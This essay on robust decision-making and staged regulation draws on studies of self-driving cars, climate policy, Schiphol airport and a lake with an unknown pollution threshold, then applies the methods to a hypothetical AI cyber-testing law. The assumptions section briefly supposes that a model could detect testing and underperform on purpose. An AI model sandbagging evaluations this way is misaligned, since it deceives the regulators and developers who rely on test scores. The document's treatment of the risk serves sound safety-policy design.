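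RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes how two researchers compared three requirements for self-driving cars across 500 scenarios. Regulators could let consumers use the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The paper describes two scenarios in detail. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and have saved 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, which takes until 2040. Buyers then adopt them faster, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

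The 10% rule did well across the whole set of futures. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes the full report as finding that the rule saved more lives in the short term in "nearly all conditions", and in the long term under every combination the researchers explored. If one rule is best in every future, it is also best on every measure in the previous section, so people no longer need to argue about whether to judge rules by worst cases or averages, but they can still dispute whether the analysts left out a future that matters.

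The researchers identified two possibilities that would weaken the case against waiting. First, if the cars could become much safer without many of them being on the road, few people would die because of the wait. The researchers considered this implausible because the software learns from driving. The second possibility is a public backlash. Kalra told RAND that a crash caused by even a fairly safe car could halt the industry and lead to more deaths in the end than caution would have. The 10% rule had performed best in their model, but because of this risk the researchers suggested that a requirement somewhere in between might save the most lives. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving start-up at the time, and says that neither he nor his companies influenced the work.

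### What the crash record adds

The cars' arrival matched neither of RAND's two scenarios. Companies have run fleets of robotaxis in limited areas instead of selling the cars to consumers. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities.

The best independent comparison is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

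In newer figures, Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, more than 270 million miles up to June 2026.

These figures weaken an assumption behind the 2017 result. By the institute's measure, Waymo came close to the 75% standard while its cars were still a tiny fraction of traffic. In the period and places that the institute studied, people drove about 222 billion miles, over 4,000 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars. A large safety gain before mass adoption now looks much more plausible than it did in 2017, so a stricter rule may have done less harm than in the model. The harm would depend on the rule's wording, because a ban on consumer use might have stopped the paid rides that gave Waymo its experience.

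However, the record comes from favourable conditions. Experts told the Los Angeles Times, in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), that the cars have driven mostly in controlled environments with mild weather. The newspaper reports that Waymo's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall may be due to a change in reporting rules, because until 2025, as IIHS explains, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage as a crash. Other companies do not publish how far their cars drive, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

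Deaths are harder still to compare. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 1.10 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2025. At that rate, about three people would have died if average drivers had driven Waymo's 270 million miles. With numbers that small, chance could easily hide a large difference. By a rough calculation, a fleet that was 10% safer would have to drive about 22 billion miles before its lower death rate could be clearly distinguished from chance. Kalra and Paddock similarly concluded in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability takes hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, too many to drive before release. A regulator who had adopted the 10% rule for deaths could not have told whether a car met it.

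A total of lives saved also leaves out who is at risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object to "safer than a human driver" as a standard partly because risk can move from one group to another even as the total falls. If a new car saved a thousand drunk drivers but killed a hundred more pedestrians, the model would record 900 lives saved, but many people would still want a rule against the car. An analyst using RDM can fix this by adding a second measure, such as pedestrian deaths, and showing the trade-off.

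Some of the backlash has also happened, though it has not stopped Waymo from expanding. The Los Angeles Times reports that San Diego's city council voted in September 2026 to ask the state for authority over when and how robotaxis operate there.

### Objections to the method

Critics can fairly say that the result depends on which futures the analysts include. In the three-rule table, the middle rule has the lowest average loss. If an analyst splits "fast progress" into two futures, one led by an American company and one by a Chinese company, with the same losses in both, the middle and strict rules tie at an average of 13. If the analyst adds a third version, the strict rule moves ahead, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Splitting a future this way does not change the worst case or the largest regret, but adding one extreme future can reverse the rankings based on them.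 If the analyst added a future of very fast progress in which the three rules lost 90, 60 and 30, the middle rule's largest regret would rise from 6 to 30, and the strict rule would be best on that measure as well.

RDM's defenders reply that every method depends on its assumptions, and that RDM at least lists them so opponents can add their own. An industry group that finds the fast futures exaggerated can run the model without them and see whether the recommendation still holds. In the climate study, the search for counterexamples went further than most critics would have gone. The defenders' reply is good when the problem is a missing combination of inputs, but weak when the model itself is wrong, because all the runs share the error, as they did in Rijnland.

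Critics also point out, correctly, that analysts who refuse to state probabilities use them anyway. Weighting three futures equally amounts to giving each a probability of one third. Counting the futures in which a rule succeeds gives every run equal weight, so the analysts' choice of how to spread the runs acts as a forecast. Even stopping at a doubling time of three months treats anything faster as too unlikely to consider. These hidden probabilities are the reason to distrust any RDM report that presents "succeeds in 79% of futures" as a probability. Careful analysts ask about likelihood last, once they know which conditions would change the choice, as with Boston's reservoirs.

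That procedure is close to ordinary expected-value analysis with a range of forecasts, and one may ask what the simulations add. The three-rule table is small enough to try it. Suppose slow and steady progress are equally likely, and vary the chance of fast progress:

| Chance of fast progress | Light | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7 | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| 20% | 12.8 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| 50% | 23.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
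| 60% | 26.4 | 14.4 | 13.2 |

The middle rule has the lowest expected loss until the chance of fast progress reaches 50%, and the strict rule has the lowest above that. If an intelligence explosion before 2029 counts as fast progress, the middle rule is better at Erdil's estimate of 10 to 20%, and the strict rule is better at Kokotajlo's estimate of over 50%. The table also shows how much each of them would lose by accepting the other's rule. At 60%, accepting the middle rule adds 1.2 to the expected loss, and at 20%, accepting the strict rule adds 3.6. The middle rule is a sensible compromise, and finding it doesn't require RDM.

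For a decision this simple, expected-value analysis does as well and is easier to explain. It has also become more flexible than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Helgeson describes a large literature in which decision theorists replace the single probability distribution with a set of distributions, sometimes weighting each one.

Decision theory, as Helgeson points out, assumes that somebody has already built the table by listing the options, dividing up the possible futures and working out what happens in each case. RDM is mostly a way of doing that work, and applied methods of this kind often have no clear rule for choosing an option at the end. In the testing example, the most useful discovery was that a reporting deadline could replace two extra tests a year. No set of probabilities over the original options would have revealed this. Experts would also struggle to give a joint probability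 for thirty interacting inputs, but they can often judge whether one box of failures is plausible.

The two methods work well in sequence. A drafter can use simulation to improve the options and find the conditions that matter, then apply a range of forecasts to what remains. If there are only two or three options and everyone agrees on their consequences, the simulation is not worth building. Building the model often takes more money and time than a public body has. Researchers have also evaluated RDM too little, in the laboratory or the field, to show how much it improves real decisions.

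### Exploratory modelling of AI policy

Very little of this work has been done for AI. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have taken a requirement for general-purpose AI through the full RDM cycle. Many people model the future of AI, but mostly for other purposes. Some run role-playing exercises in which officials experience a crisis. Others, such as Lifland and colleagues, produce probabilistic forecasts without testing what a rule would change. The self-driving car study is still the nearest precedent, and it concerned a product whose failures the authorities already counted.

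The number of possible futures is a reason to test a rule by computer. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a rule based on computing power would survive a crisis over Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chip production takes place. China might block chip exports, block imports of materials, or invade. The factories might keep running, stand idle, or be destroyed. The United States might have built its own factories, stockpiled chips, offered visas to Taiwanese engineers, or done none of these. That makes 36 cases before accounting for how fast AI is improving. A computer can run all of them, each at a hundred rates of progress, whereas workshop participants can discuss only three or four in an afternoon.

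Free packages such as the Exploratory Modeling and Analysis Workbench already generate the runs and search them for the ranges of conditions in which failures cluster. A research group could build one open model of AI progress, chip supply and government response, and let think tanks adapt it to the rules they are drafting. If they shared a model, though, organisations that now make different mistakes would start to make the same ones, and a company that opposed a rule could use the model to work out what the rule's supporters would do next.

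Estimating how much harm an AI system's abilities will cause is harder. The car study could multiply miles by deaths per mile. Nobody has a comparable figure for a model that helps people break into computers, and a simulation that used an invented figure would mostly reflect guesses. The first useful simulations will probably deal with requirements whose failure people can define without that figure: how often to test, how quickly to report, and how long a safeguard takes to build compared with how long the abilities take to arrive.

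## When a staged rule does better than a fixed one

Suppose the legislature choosing between the light, middle and strict rules also considers a staged rule. It starts slightly stricter than the light rule and tightens almost to the strict level if a test of dangerous abilities shows fast progress. In the same invented units, its losses in the three futures are 4, 8 and 16 if the trigger works. If the trigger fires late, the loss in the fast future is 32.

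| Rule | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 10 | 40 | 26 |
| Middle | 5 | 7 | 20 | 6 |
| Strict | 12 | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Staged, trigger on time | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Staged, trigger late | 4 | 8 | 32 | 18 |

With a working trigger, the staged rule has an average loss of 9.3, lower than the middle rule's 10.7. Even then, it is not the best choice in any single future, but its loss is never more than 2 above that of the best rule. A legislator who looks only at the worst case would still choose the strict rule.

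If the trigger fires late, developers spend the dangerous period under a requirement meant for slower progress, and the staged rule's largest regret rises from 2 to 18. Let *p* be the chance that the trigger fires late when progress is fast. The staged rule's expected loss in the fast future is then 16(1 − *p*) + 32*p*, or 16 + 16*p*. This equals the middle rule's loss of 20 when *p* is one quarter, and the middle rule is better when *p* is higher.

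If slow and steady progress are equally likely, the staged and middle rules both average a loss of 6 across those two futures, so only the fast future separates them. Erdil and Kokotajlo could therefore disagree about an intelligence explosion and still both prefer the staged rule to the middle one, provided they expect the trigger to work more than three times in four. The choice between the staged and strict rules does depend on the forecast. At a 20% chance of fast progress, the staged rule has the lower expected loss even if the trigger is certain to be late. At 60%, it has the lower expected loss only if the chance of lateness is below one eighth.

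Past experience is a poor guide to *p* because *p* describes only fast futures. A trigger that has worked during several years of slow progress may still fire late once AI abilities double every three months.

### Adaptive and fixed climate policies

In *When We Don't Know the Costs or the Benefits*, Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes (1996) simulated a similar choice in climate policy, comparing an adaptive policy with two fixed ones that had many supporters. Under "Do-a-Little", countries made no near-term cuts in emissions. Under "Emissions-Stabilization", they brought global emissions back to about the 1990 level and held them there until the mid-twenty-first century. The adaptive policy began with cuts between these two. Countries then cut at least as fast as under Emissions-Stabilization if climate damage rose or the price of cutting emissions fell quickly enough.

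The researchers ran all three policies through linked models of the climate and the economy. In some futures the climate changed abruptly, in others it did little damage, and in some a new technology made emissions cuts very cheap. Each fixed policy did well where its assumptions were right but could fail severely where they were wrong, while the adaptive policy avoided the large errors. *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* (Lempert and Schlesinger, 2000) reports that the adaptive policy did significantly better on average than either fixed policy unless people could predict the future with about 95% accuracy.

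Lempert and Schlesinger admit that this is not very surprising, and their study's design favored adapting because it included no fixed policy between the two extremes. In the table of AI rules, by contrast, the middle rule is the staged rule's closest rival. The study is therefore good evidence that adapting is better than betting on one forecast, but weaker evidence that it is better than a fixed compromise.

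A defender of forecasting could also object that governments revise most policies anyway, so analysts need only recalculate the best one every few years. Lempert and Schlesinger reply that managing those revisions is the decision-makers' real problem, so an analysis should include them from the start. The objection still matters when drafting an AI requirement, because the alternative to a staged rule is often a fixed rule that the legislature can amend. Staging helps only if the agreed trigger works faster or more reliably than an amendment would.

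In later work, the researchers added natural swings in the climate, which can hide a harmful trend until it is too late or be mistaken for one. Adaptive policies remained robust in most cases, even when the swings were large. The researchers also found a trade-off between the size of the early cuts and how confident policymakers should be that apparent damage is real before reacting to it. For AI, this suggests that a regulator who starts with a light requirement may have to act on one worrying test score, while a regulator who starts with a stricter one can repeat the test first.

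The best size for the early cuts depended heavily on people's expectations about the future, but the best response to a new technology depended much less on those expectations. Parties who can't agree on how strict an AI rule should be today may therefore find it easier to agree on what should happen if the evidence changes.

### A runway that waits for traffic

*Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010) tested an adaptive plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport against a master plan, a fixed blueprint based on a demand forecast. Under the master plan, a new runway opened in 2020 and up to 70,000 flights a year moved to two smaller airports, regardless of demand.

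Under the adaptive plan, the authorities reserved land for the runway and prepared to build it quickly, but construction began only when traffic passed 450,000 flights a year. The runway opened five years later. As traffic approached 510,000, some flights moved to the smaller airports. If the area affected by noise grew by 20%, the airport offered fewer take-off and landing slots, and if it grew by 50%, fewer still. If the area shrank by 20%, the airport offered more.

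The researchers tested each plan under 40 combinations of assumptions about factors such as wind, population and aircraft technology. They ran each plan fifty times under every combination, with a different random path of demand each time, for a total of 2,000 runs per plan. The table shows the lowest and highest results over thirty years.

| Measure | Master plan | Adaptive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Area affected by noise at the end | 2.4 to 44.2 km² | 6.7 to 37.8 km² |
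| Index of risk to people on the ground | 0.6 to 2.4 | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| Peak traffic as a share of runway capacity | 90% to 150% | 90% to 130% |
| Flights the airport could not accommodate | 0 to 540,449 | 0 to 948,461 |

The adaptive plan made the worst cases milder on every measure except unmet demand, where its worst case was about 75% higher. This happened because the noise triggers limit flights, which in effect moved some of the burden of high demand from people living near the airport to people who wanted to fly. Still, about 99% of runs ended with little unmet demand.

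The master plan often looked better on noise in ordinary runs because it sent flights to other airports even when Schiphol had room for them, and the model did not count the noise at those airports. When Kwakkel and colleagues combined five measures into one score, the adaptive plan had fewer bad outcomes, and its best results were only slightly worse. That score depends on how one values a quiet night against a cancelled flight.

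The simulation also assumed that construction would begin as soon as traffic reached the trigger and that the runway would always open on time. Even then, traffic growing by more than about 2.5% a year would pass 510,000 before the runway was ready, so the plan needed the smaller airports as well. In practice, lawsuits or an election during those five years could delay the project.

### A lake with an unknown limit

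Noise and traffic usually build up noticeably. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, studied a problem with much less warning. A village beside a clear lake wants to grow, but growth adds phosphorus to the water. Above some critical concentration, which nobody knows exactly, the lake turns cloudy, perhaps for good.

ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a course exercise that partly reproduces the study, explains the model. Each year the lake keeps 20% of its phosphorus, receives about 0.1 from natural sources, and receives whatever the village adds. Once it is cloudy, it also recycles 0.25 a year. If *X* is the concentration and *L* is the village's pollution, then on average

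*X*(next year) = 0.2*X* + 0.1 + *L*, plus 0.25 if *X* has reached the threshold.

In the exercise, the threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and the best evidence puts it near 0.8. A village that fully trusts this evidence and wants the best average result should start by adding 0.31 a year. That raises the concentration from 0.125 to about 0.435 in the first year, which is enough to turn the lake cloudy if the threshold is really 0.3.

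Stopping all pollution would not clear the lake. With *L* at zero, a cloudy lake settles at 0.35/0.8, or about 0.44, which is still above the threshold of 0.3, and only an extraordinarily low natural inflow could clear it. If the threshold were 0.6, the lake would normally clear within a year after the village stopped polluting. The effects of the same mistake can therefore be brief or practically permanent, and the village cannot know in advance which.

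In the model, the village can get accurate readings of where the threshold is only when it is close, because the noise in them is multiplied by *e* to the power of (distance/0.1)². At a distance of 0.2, the readings are about 55 times as noisy as at the threshold. In the exercise's simulation with a threshold of 0.3, the village cut its pollution sharply only after the lake had turned cloudy. By then it knew roughly where the threshold was, but the evidence had come too late to prevent the damage.

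The exercise compares this confident plan with a much more cautious one that starts by adding only 0.01 a year. If the threshold is 0.9, the village loses 8 units of value by choosing the cautious plan. If it is 0.3, the village loses 293 by choosing the confident plan. If these were the only two possible thresholds, the village should choose the confident plan only if it was more than 97% sure that the threshold was 0.9. The figures come from the lecturer's code and an estimate of the cautious plan's settings, so they are not Lempert and Collins's results, but the imbalance is so large that moderate errors would not change the choice.

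Lempert and Collins compared maximising the average result, following the precautionary principle, and choosing a robust strategy. They defined robustness in three ways: giving up some optimal performance to depend less on assumptions, doing acceptably well in many futures, and keeping options open. All three definitions led to similar strategies. They concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the one with the best average when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough policies to choose from. According to Uncertain Futures' *The Lake Problem*, an earlier paper by Peterson, Carpenter and Brock found that managing a lake to maximise the average result can make it collapse periodically.

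Lempert and Collins also think robust methods keep the spirit of the precautionary principle while addressing some of its shortcomings. In their model, for example, if the village refuses to add any phosphorus until it has located the threshold, it may never locate it, because readings taken that far from the threshold are almost pure noise.

Pannell (2012), in *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making*, warns against managing an uncertain threshold as if it were a cliff edge, because the risk of crossing it rises gradually, like a hill slope. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, each extra 0.06 of phosphorus within that range adds ten percentage points to the chance of collapse. Treating the risk as a slope is the right way to decide how much to pollute today, because a little more caution always makes collapse a little less likely. But crossing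 the threshold still causes a sudden collapse, and a staged rule needs warning before that happens.

### The value of waiting and the cost of delay

Waiting is more useful where evidence arrives before the harm. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". A legislature that knew in advance how fast AI would progress could pick the best fixed rule for each future, and its average loss would be 7.7. Without that knowledge, the best fixed rule has an average loss of 10.7, so knowing the future would reduce the average loss by 3. A staged rule with a working trigger has an average loss of 9.3, which achieves a little under half of that reduction without requiring anyone to make a forecast.

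Keeping the choice open also costs something. Schiphol had to leave the land for its runway empty, and someone has to pay for regular tests of AI models even if the trigger never fires. *Dynamic Adaptive Policies* (Yzer, Walker and colleagues, 2014) used methods for valuing options to compare the costs and benefits of a fixed and an adaptive policy for a large project at Schiphol. The adaptive policy did better, but the paper calls this only a first indication that such policies might improve the financial case for large projects.

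The cost of delay, which is the harm done between the moment a stricter rule is needed and the moment it takes effect, counts against the option value. In the table, this cost is the extra 16 that the staged rule loses when its trigger is late. A legislature cannot tell from uncertainty alone whether the option value or the cost of delay is greater. *Uncertainty and the Benefits of Climate Policies* (Newbold and Daigneault, 2010) explains that the effect of uncertainty on the best stringency depends on the risks of acting now compared with waiting, how much people can learn and at what cost, and what they cannot reverse.

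In AI policy, this problem is known as the "evidence dilemma". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review to which over 100 experts contributed, uses the term because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm. The law firm Wiggin notes that recommending specific policies is outside the review's scope, so readers must decide for themselves how to respond to the dilemma.

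Under a staged rule, the legislature adopts a first stage on the evidence it has and states what further evidence would justify the next one. It can also state what evidence would justify going back, which makes an ineffective measure easier to remove. This works only if the missing evidence arrives before the harm. A climate policy can use observed damage as a trigger because climate damage usually builds up over decades. If a rule for AI models waited for the first successful attack on a power network, the next stage would come too late to prevent that attack. Testing a model's capabilities before its release might give a warning in time.

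### The case for starting strict

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm before the science is settled. It is better used only to decide where a rule should begin, with the expectation that the rule will change. Critics can easily attack a version that bans everything nobody has proved safe.

The argument for starting strict is that an overly strict rule is easier to correct than an overly lax one. If a rule turns out to be too strict, the legislature can relax it and end most of the burden. If it turns out to be too lax, someone may already have stolen a model's weights or used a model to start a pandemic, and no later rule can undo that. The argument holds even if a catastrophe is unlikely, as long as one is plausible, the warning may come too late, and relaxing a strict rule is easier than catching up after a lax one. Kolt and colleagues argue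 for early action on similar grounds.

San Francisco's planning for sea-level rise follows the same adaptive logic but starts near the strict end. According to PreventionWeb, the US Army Corps of Engineers considered rises of 2, 3.5 and 7 feet by 2100. In January 2024 it recommended preparing for 7 feet in the short run and considering corrections in the 2050s. Slowing down an ambitious programme in mid-century would cost less than speeding up one that had proved too modest.

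McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, found support for early strictness in a climate model in which warming could permanently shut down a major Atlantic current. One of their methods scores a strategy by

*β* × (its expected result) + (1 − *β*) × (its result in the worst cases),

where *β* is the decision-maker's confidence in the probabilities. The more robust strategies included more spending on emission cuts in the near term. A similar score, applied to the AI rules with equal weight on each future, favours the strict rule over a staged rule with a working trigger once *β* falls below 0.375. If the trigger is late, the strict rule is better at every level of confidence.

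The asymmetry is weaker than it first appears, because strict rules can also do permanent harm. Relaxing a rule later does not help a patient who died while it delayed a treatment. In RAND's comparison of rules for self-driving cars, waiting until the cars were nearly perfect also led to additional deaths. A strict rule can also prevent people from gathering the evidence that would justify relaxing it. A developer who may not release a model at all learns little about how people would use it, much like the village that adds no phosphorus.

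A legislature that starts with a strict rule should say from the start which results would lead it to relax the rule, and allow enough limited use to produce them. Waymo's paid rides in a few cities provided this kind of evidence. Under those conditions, the case for starting strict is convincing for model weights and for models that could help someone cause a pandemic. It is much less convincing for software that screens job applicants, because people can usually find and correct the software's mistakes while it is in use.

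### Four conditions for staging a requirement

A staged rule is likely to do better than a good fixed rule if the signal comes early enough, the response is fast enough, errors can be undone, and the people responsible keep the commitment.

The signal that triggers the next stage has to come before the harm, and before the current rule stops working. A model's score on a test of dangerous abilities might meet this condition if the test can detect weak versions of the ability. Jumps in ability make this harder, because a model that improves as suddenly as o3 did on its mathematics benchmark could pass several triggers at once, and a four-stage rule would then work like a two-stage one.

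A staged rule works only if the response can take effect between the warning signal and the harm. A regulator could shorten a reporting deadline within weeks, so reporting duties are easy to stage. The strongest protection for model weights may take so long to build that either developers have to start before the trigger is met or the rule has to be strict from the beginning.

The trigger has to be more reliable when errors are harder to undo. Let *D* be the staged rule's loss in the fast future when the trigger is late, and let *p* be the probability that it is late. The staged and middle rules tie when *p* = 4/(*D* − 16). In the table, *D* is 32, so they tie when *p* is one quarter. If people could repair half of the extra harm, *D* would be 24, and the staged rule would be better as long as the trigger were late less than half the time. If the harm were permanent and *D* were 96, the staged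 rule would be better only if the trigger were late less than one time in twenty.

The commitment matters because a trigger that people ignore does as much damage as one that fires late. The simulated governments and airport authorities always did what their plans required, but a real regulator may face a company that calls the test unfair, or a minister who wants to wait for another result. Suppose three things each have a 90% chance of happening in the fast future: the signal comes in time, the response is fast enough, and the authorities act as they promised. If these chances are independent, all three happen only 73% of the time. The staged rule then fails the other 27%, and the legislature would have done better with the middle rule.

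## How to design a staged rule

A legislature that thinks its requirement meets these four conditions can use either of two step-by-step methods to design the rule. In dynamic adaptive planning (DAP), the legislature starts with one rule and protects it against the ways it could fail. In dynamic adaptive policy pathways (DAPP), the legislature compares sequences of rules to find a first step that leaves good next steps available.

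An early version of DAP comes from aviation. RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) describes a process RAND developed for three Dutch ministries. Walker, Rahman and Cave (2001) then proposed an adaptive approach for public policy in general. They argued that a policy should combine actions that cannot wait, commitments that shape the future, and actions that preserve flexibility.

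This section uses the example of a hypothetical law that requires developers to test each new AI model for dangerous cyber abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, before releasing it. All the numbers in the example are invented.

### The objective and the basic rule

In *Dynamic Adaptive Planning (DAP)*, Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel illustrate the method with a simplified plan for Schiphol airport. The first step is to state the objective, the constraints and what would count as success. One of Schiphol's own goals was to make room for its main airline, KLM, to expand, which assumed that aviation would keep growing. The simplified plan replaces this with the goal of keeping the airport's market share, which Schiphol could achieve even if aviation shrank.

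The objective of an AI law should also not depend on a forecast. For example, the objective "keep up with rapidly improving models" assumes that models will improve rapidly. A better objective would be for the test to find at least 90% of the dangerous cyber abilities that anyone discovers in a model within a year of its release. The constraints might be that testing delays a release by no more than eight weeks and that small developers can afford the testing.

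The second step is to write the basic rule. At Schiphol, the airport would immediately use its runways more efficiently and pay for noise insulation, but only draw up plans for a new runway and terminal. The cyber law could likewise start with a light requirement and name the stricter ones in advance:

| Stage | What happens before a model's release |
|---|---|
| Basic test | The developer runs a standard set of automated attack tasks and reports the results. |
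| Expert test | Outside experts also spend four weeks using the model, with its safeguards off, to attack a defended network. |
| Government test | A government team replaces the outside experts and spends eight weeks testing many copies of the model working together. |
| Relaxing step | The developer needs only the basic test if the model is no more able than one that anyone has been able to download for six months. |

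### Finding the assumptions that could sink the rule

The next step in DAP comes from assumption-based planning, which Dewar and colleagues published at RAND in 1993. An assumption is a claim about the world that underlies a plan. It is load-bearing if the plan would miss its objectives if the assumption were false, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it false during the plan's lifetime. Drafters should worry about assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

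| Stage | Assumption | Load-bearing | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | Developers can run their own models before release. | Yes | No |
| Basic test | The test costs less than $500,000. | No | Yes |
| Basic test | Models do their best on the test. | Yes | Yes |
| Expert test | There are enough independent experts. | Yes | Yes |
| Government test | Eight weeks is long enough to find what many copies can do together. | Yes | Yes |
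| Relaxing step | A model that scores no higher than a free one adds no new danger. | Yes | Yes |

A model might detect that it is being tested and underperform, in which case a low score would be very weak evidence that it lacks the ability. The assumption behind the relaxing step could fail if a new model were no better at attacking networks than the free one but a hundred times cheaper to run. Criminals could then attack a hundred companies for what one attack used to cost.

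Drafters can find such assumptions by asking of each sentence in the rule what would have to be true for it to work. They can also ask experts, or use the boxes of failures from RDM. Walker and colleagues recommend involving the agencies that will run the plan, because a drafter who has never hired security testers may not notice that the rule depends on their being available.

### Protecting the rule from the first day

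Some weaknesses are worth addressing before anything goes wrong. The table compares actions Walker and colleagues propose for Schiphol with equivalents for the cyber law.

| Type of action | Purpose | Schiphol | Cyber law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigating | Reduce the harm from a near-certain problem | Compensate residents in the noisiest zone | Replace old test tasks every three months, because models will have learned them |
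| Hedging | Reduce the harm from an uncertain problem | Prepare plans for a sixth runway in case the winds change | Have experts retest one model in ten, in case models hold back |
| Seizing | Use a near-certain opportunity | Help passengers who arrange their own connecting flights | Tell software owners about the flaws that models find during tests |
| Shaping | Change outside events | Work closely with KLM so that it is less likely to leave | Pay to train more independent testers |

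Hedging limits the loss from an event without making the event less likely, as car insurance does for a crash, whereas shaping changes the likelihood. The handbook chapter adds a fifth type, exploiting, for opportunities that may never arise, but the Schiphol plan contains no example of it.

Some actions serve two purposes. For example, retesting one model in ten guards against models that score below their true ability, and it gives the experts practice before the law requires them to test every model.

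### Preparing the responses

The remaining steps are to choose signposts and triggers and to prepare a response to each trigger. A defensive response protects the rule without changing it. A corrective response adjusts the rule, and a capitalizing response takes advantage of good news. Reassessment reopens the whole plan when its objectives or main assumptions no longer hold.

One signpost can have several triggers. If KLM moved 25% of its flights away from Schiphol, the airport would respond defensively by looking for other airlines. At 50%, it would take corrective action by converting its terminal for passengers who start or end their journeys in Amsterdam. At 80%, it would reassess the whole plan. Walker and colleagues chose these percentages only for illustration.

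In the cyber law, the main signpost is the longest attack that the best model can complete without help, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The best model on the day the law takes effect scores 1. When the score reaches a trigger, the law switches all new models to the next test, which is a corrective response. The relaxing step is a capitalizing response, and it also spares developers of weak models from tests meant for the strongest. If many developers reported their results late, the regulator could hire more inspectors, which would be a defensive response.

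The law would need reassessment if a model damaged outside computers while its developer was still building it. Its drafters based every stage on the assumption that the danger begins at release, so a stricter test before release would not help. They would have to write a different rule, but they could reuse much of what they had learned about tests and testers.

Preparing a response means doing as much of the work as possible before the trigger. Walker and colleagues mention studies, engineering designs, and political and financial plans, which planners store until needed. For the government test, this could include building the test network, agreeing a budget and recruiting the team.

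They also acknowledge that DAP has drawbacks. The plan may cost more than a fixed one if nobody ever needs the responses, and years of monitoring can be complicated and expensive. Politicians may also resist committing in advance, which is probably the most serious drawback for AI.

### Mapping the paths

DAP helps drafters protect a basic rule but offers little help in choosing that rule or ordering later ones. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) tries to fill this gap by combining DAP with adaptation pathways, a method from water management.

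In DAPP, planners define success and work out when the present rule will stop achieving it. They list possible replacements, find each one's tipping point, and discard those that do not work. Then they join the remaining rules into sequences in which each rule takes over before the previous one fails. They choose a few preferred sequences, add the protective actions and triggers from DAP, and decide what to do now and what can wait.

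The result looks like a metro map. Each line is a rule, and the last station is that rule's tipping point. Transfer stations mark where planners can switch to another rule, but some switches are impossible, and some lines end with no connection to another.

To draw the map for the cyber law, suppose that the basic test meets the 90% objective until the score reaches 8, the expert test until it reaches 64, and the government test until it reaches 1,024. If the score doubles every *d* months, a test that works up to a score of *N* lasts *d* × log₂*N* months from the day the law takes effect. The table shows how long each test would last if the score doubles every 12 months (slow), 6 months (steady) or 3 months (fast). It also includes a version of the basic test in which the legislature wins the industry's support by promising that no outsider will examine a model for five years.

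| Rule | Slow | Steady | Fast | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 36 months | 18 months | 9 months | Expert test, or government test if the team is ready |
| Basic test with the promise | 36 months | 18 months | 9 months | None for five years |
| Expert test | 72 months | 36 months | 18 months | Government test, or basic test for weaker models |
| Government test | 120 months | 60 months | 30 months | Reassessment |

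The promise creates a dead end, but a legislature that judged only the first stage would see no reason to refuse it, because the promise does not make the basic test any worse.

Haasnoot and colleagues found a similar trap in their plan for the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake. As the sea rises, the Dutch could protect the surrounding land by letting the lake rise too and building higher dikes, or by keeping the lake at its current level and installing large pumps. A higher lake could also store more fresh water for droughts. Choosing the pumps would mean giving up the drought measures that depend on a higher lake.

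They say that the date of a tipping point only has to be roughly right, such as about 50 years away, but possibly 40 or 60. But in the cyber law, the longest time estimate for each test is four times the shortest, so drafters should mark the map in test scores instead of years. The points on the map then stay in the same order whichever forecast is right, and only the time taken to reach them changes.

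Lead times determine which first step is best. Suppose it takes six months to organise the expert test and 18 months to set up the government test. If the regulator prepares in advance, it can introduce either test within three months of the trigger. Under fast progress, the score doubles in those three months, so the triggers have to be set at half the tipping points, at scores of 4 and 32. The next table shows for how many months of the first five years each approach would miss the objective.

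| First step | Slow | Steady | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test with the promise | 24 | 42 | 51 |
| Basic test, with no preparation until a trigger | 0 | 12 | 45 |
| Basic test, with preparation for both later tests from the first day | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Expert test as soon as possible, with preparation for the government test from the first day | 0 | 0 | 30 |

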